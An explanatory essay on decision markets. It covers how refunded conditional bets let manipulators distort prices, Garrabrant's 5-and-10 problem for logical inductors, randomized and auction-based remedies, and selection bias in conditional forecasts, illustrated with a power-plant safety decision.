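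Correctors can profit, but only if they change the decision. A trader who lowers the contractor's price from 1.2% to 1.1% just gets a refund, while one who lowers it to 0.1% makes the contract count and expects to earn the usual profit. On this LMSR that takes about $248, which one determined trader could afford. The contractor can then raise the price again just before the committee meets, and everyone gets a refund, including the corrector. The last person to trade has the advantage, and the contractor loses only the use of his money for a while by trying.

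### The 5-and-10 example

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found that the same error can last forever in a logical inductor, the ensemble of every efficient trading strategy. Each day, a computer program must take either 5 or 10, and its payoff is a tenth of the number it takes. It consults the market's expected payoff for each choice and takes 5 if that looks better, and 10 otherwise. It should obviously take 10. Garrabrant constructed a logical inductor that leads it to take 5 instead:

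1. One trader starts with most of the wealth.
2. Every day, this trader bets on conditional contracts until the expected payoff is about 0.5 if the program takes 5, and about 0 if it takes 10.
3. The program compares the two figures and takes 5.
4. The payoff is 0.5, so the trader's bets about 5 were accurate. The bets about 10 don't count.
5. The trader has lost no money and does the same the next day.

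The logical induction criterion allows the first premise, even though it looks extreme, just as it allowed a manipulator with a billion dollars. The example proves that some logical inductors give bad advice, not that all do. When a reader asked how representative the rich trader was, the researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that logical inductors' behavior is hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

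The second premise requires that nobody else can afford to move the price. In an ordinary market, traders who knew that 10 pays more would win money from the rich trader until they could move it. Here they get refunds, so they never become rich enough to do so.

The third step depends on the program learning about payoffs only from the market. Eisenstat pointed out that a logical inductor could solve this particular problem by giving probability 1 to everything already proved, because it is easy to prove that taking 10 pays 1. The example is meant to stand for harder decisions, where nobody can prove an action's outcome, such as whether a plant will have an accident, and the market has to generalize from experience.

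The fourth step is the hardest to avoid. The reader who asked about the rich trader also suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not take money from the rich trader, because a conditional bet loses only if the program actually takes 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

The fifth step also assumes that each day's result is known before the next day's trading. If results arrive later, the trader can use the same method on days that are further apart.

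### Taking actions at random

The obvious remedy is to take every action occasionally. Garrabrant considers a program that takes any action whose market probability has fallen below a small number ε. The rich trader then loses money whenever the program takes 10, and the program ends up taking 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market of this general type needs some randomness. Every action must have some chance of being taken if honest forecasts are to be every trader's best choice, whatever the final prices. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action the committee will never take. Any given report earns both the same amount on average, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for each. Dynomight gives a similar argument for a single market that cancels its trades when the price is too low.

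A small chance is enough if the committee scales up the payouts to match. If it takes an action with probability φ, it multiplies payments for that action by 1/φ. The two factors cancel, so traders expect to earn what they would in an ordinary market. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If the assistant might choose any question and gives rarely chosen ones proportionally more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses the same scaling in a method for choosing public projects.

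When φ is 0.1%, quoting 10% for a true probability of 90% again costs $176 on average, but the sums at risk are a thousand times larger. The sponsor of an LMSR that opens at 50% with b at 100 could lose $69,315 instead of $69.31. Under the version with scaled scores, whoever corrects the quote must be able to pay about $220,000, and the engineer who has seen the cracked valve probably can't.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) remove the burden on traders by selling contracts at ordinary prices that pay 1/φ dollars each. The corrector then risks only $219.72, but the sponsor's possible loss no longer has a limit that anyone can calculate in advance. With φ at 0.1%, a trader could buy 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO contracts for $1,000 without moving the price, and would collect $1 million if the committee took the action. The expected payout equals the price if the committee's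 draw is fair, but the bet would be very profitable for somebody who could rig the draw. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on the risk by selling such bundles.

The more serious problem is that the committee must sometimes do what it believes is dangerous. Suppose it decides to buy the precautions but skips them in one case out of a thousand. Skipping them saves $10 million, but an accident would cost $1 billion.

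| Risk without the precautions | Average cost of the random draw, per decision |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | $1,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 |
| 90% | $890,000 |

The draw does little harm when the decision is close and great harm when the danger is obvious. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* makes the same objection with the extreme case of a program that has to try everything and would eventually press a button that destroys the world. The paper recommends trying an action only when the information is worth the risk. This is sensible, but it leaves the prices of the most dangerous actions untested, and those are the prices a manipulator can most safely distort.

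Chen and colleagues note that traders must also believe that every action has some chance of being chosen, though they do not need to know the exact probabilities. Few people would believe that a committee would run a plant with a 90% risk of disaster because a random draw selected that option. If traders expect the committee to ignore the draw, they will again expect their bets to be refunded.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved. Randomly refusing a good change usually does less harm than randomly making a bad one. At the plant, though, the change is buying precautions, so refusing it is the dangerous choice. The contractor's false alarm would count in only 5% of cases, so it would cost him about 3 cents on average unless the committee also multiplied the payouts by 20.

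Random trials can also mislead. Garrabrant describes a program that gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if the market predicts that it will take 5. Its random trials do not change the prediction, so the program learns from them only that taking 10 earns a higher reward, and it misses the much larger one. Similarly, if the plant's staff took extra care whenever they knew a random draw had removed the precautions, the results would understate the risk of leaving the precautions out deliberately.

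*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using proxy forecasts to avoid random decisions, which make rewards erratic and the sponsor's largest possible loss very high when probabilities are small. For the backup valve, a simple proxy might be whether an identical valve passes a bench test, which the committee could observe whatever it decided about the plant. The contract would then always settle, but the committee would still have to judge how well the test predicts an accident.

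### Bidding for control of the decision

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) have traders bid for the right to choose the program's action, rather than asking them what would happen if the program took each action. Each trader is a small program that recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The trader with the highest promise pays that amount, decides the action, and receives the reward that follows. No trader can promise more than its wealth. All traders receive small allowances, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

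In the 5-and-10 example, the rich trader can no longer keep the program from taking 10 by calling it worthless, because an action that nobody recommends has no price. Suppose an honest trader recommends 10 and promises 0.9. It wins, pays 0.9 and receives 1, gaining 0.1. To make the program take 5, the rich trader would have to promise more than 0.9 and would get back 0.5, so it would lose more than 0.4 each day and could continue only until it ran out of money.

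Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the program's estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average. The program can also ignore a trader that keeps promising more only if it has tested that trader and found its promises increasingly false in total. Therefore, if an action can be efficiently shown to yield at least a certain reward, the program's average reward will eventually be at least that high. They do not require the program to choose randomly, which they consider an implausible demand on a rational agent.

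How well this would protect the committee depends on who is bidding. Suppose the reward is 1 if the committee spends nothing and there is no accident, 0.99 if it buys the precautions, and 0 if there is an accident.

If the true risk is 0.1%, an honest trader who recommends skipping the precautions can promise up to 0.999. The contractor has to promise more and gets back 0.99, so each false alarm costs him at least 0.009, with no refund. If a reward of 1 were worth the full $1 billion, that loss would be $9 million, but only someone with nearly $1 billion could bid. If it were worth $100, the loss would be 90 cents, the same as the outlay on the LMSR.

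If the true risk is 1.1%, the owner's trader has to promise slightly more than 0.99 to go without the precautions. It gains almost 0.01 each time there is no accident and loses 0.99 when there is one. Its average loss is only about 0.001 per decision, and it has an even chance of making money on all of the first 62 decisions. The auction removes the refund that protected the contractor, but exposing the owner still takes a long time because accidents are rare.

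The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the program tries to maximize the reward from the current decision, regardless of how it affects later ones. It must keep testing traders that promise high rewards, including those that recommend something disastrous. Because it outputs a decision and a promised reward instead of a probability for each action, the committee would not learn how dangerous the rejected option was.

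### When the decision itself is evidence

Recent criticism of decision markets mostly concerns a flaw that exists even without manipulation. A conditional price estimates what will happen if the committee *turns out* to take an action, which can differ from what the action would cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a plant has a cracked valve. Without precautions, the risk of an accident is 5% if the valve is cracked and 0.1% if it is not, or 1.3% on average. If traders expect the committee to inspect the valve and buy the precautions only if it finds a crack, the right price for "an accident if the committee does not buy" is 0.1%. Somebody who skipped both the inspection and the precautions because of this price would accept thirteen times the risk it seems to show.

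According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, critics have made versions of this point since at least 2015. The essay adds that traders can profit by betting on how well an organization is doing anyway, while the organization is harmed by the bad policies that result.

Dynomight argues that deciding by market price does not solve the problem. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The operator will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay nearly $1 for a contract on B, because it will count only if B always lands heads.

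Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market, revealing the truth about B 24 hours before the close. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B far above A before the reveal, but the closing prices were right. Dynomight then described a version in which the decision is equally likely to come before or after the reveal. The fair price of B before the reveal is then about 74 cents, so the operator would flip B if the decision came first, although A is slightly better. The same calculation would favor B even if its chance of heads were only 43%.

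Commenters on Dynomight's essay objected that whoever pushes an action into first place has to believe in it, because that trader's bet will then count. This is right if the decision follows immediately. In Dynomight's second version, the trader who pushes B into first place can still hope that the truth will come out before the decision and bring either a large gain or a refund. Hanson accepts that prices are biased when information can arrive between the trading and the decision, and says operators should avoid that sequence. They can announce the decision just before they make it, let people with inside knowledge trade, and include "wait" as an option.

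These precautions deal with selection, but they do not stop the contractor, who wants a false price when the decision is made and gets his money back if he succeeds. A commenter on Dynomight's essay suspected that a rich enough manipulator could control a decision market indefinitely, because better-informed traders never win his money on actions that nobody takes. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways that people who propose a policy can raise the price conditional on its passing without making the policy more valuable. Its remedies need human reviewers, so a market that used them could not run on its own.

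Experiments offer little help in judging how serious the danger is. Bailey's market tested selection and had no manipulator. In the laboratory markets of Choo and colleagues, manipulators tried to sway a vote, but the securities paid out regardless of what the managers chose, so a successful manipulator got no refund. Manipulators generally could not push the price of their favored security above the winner's, but this finding may not carry over to decision markets, where the same attempt would cost less.
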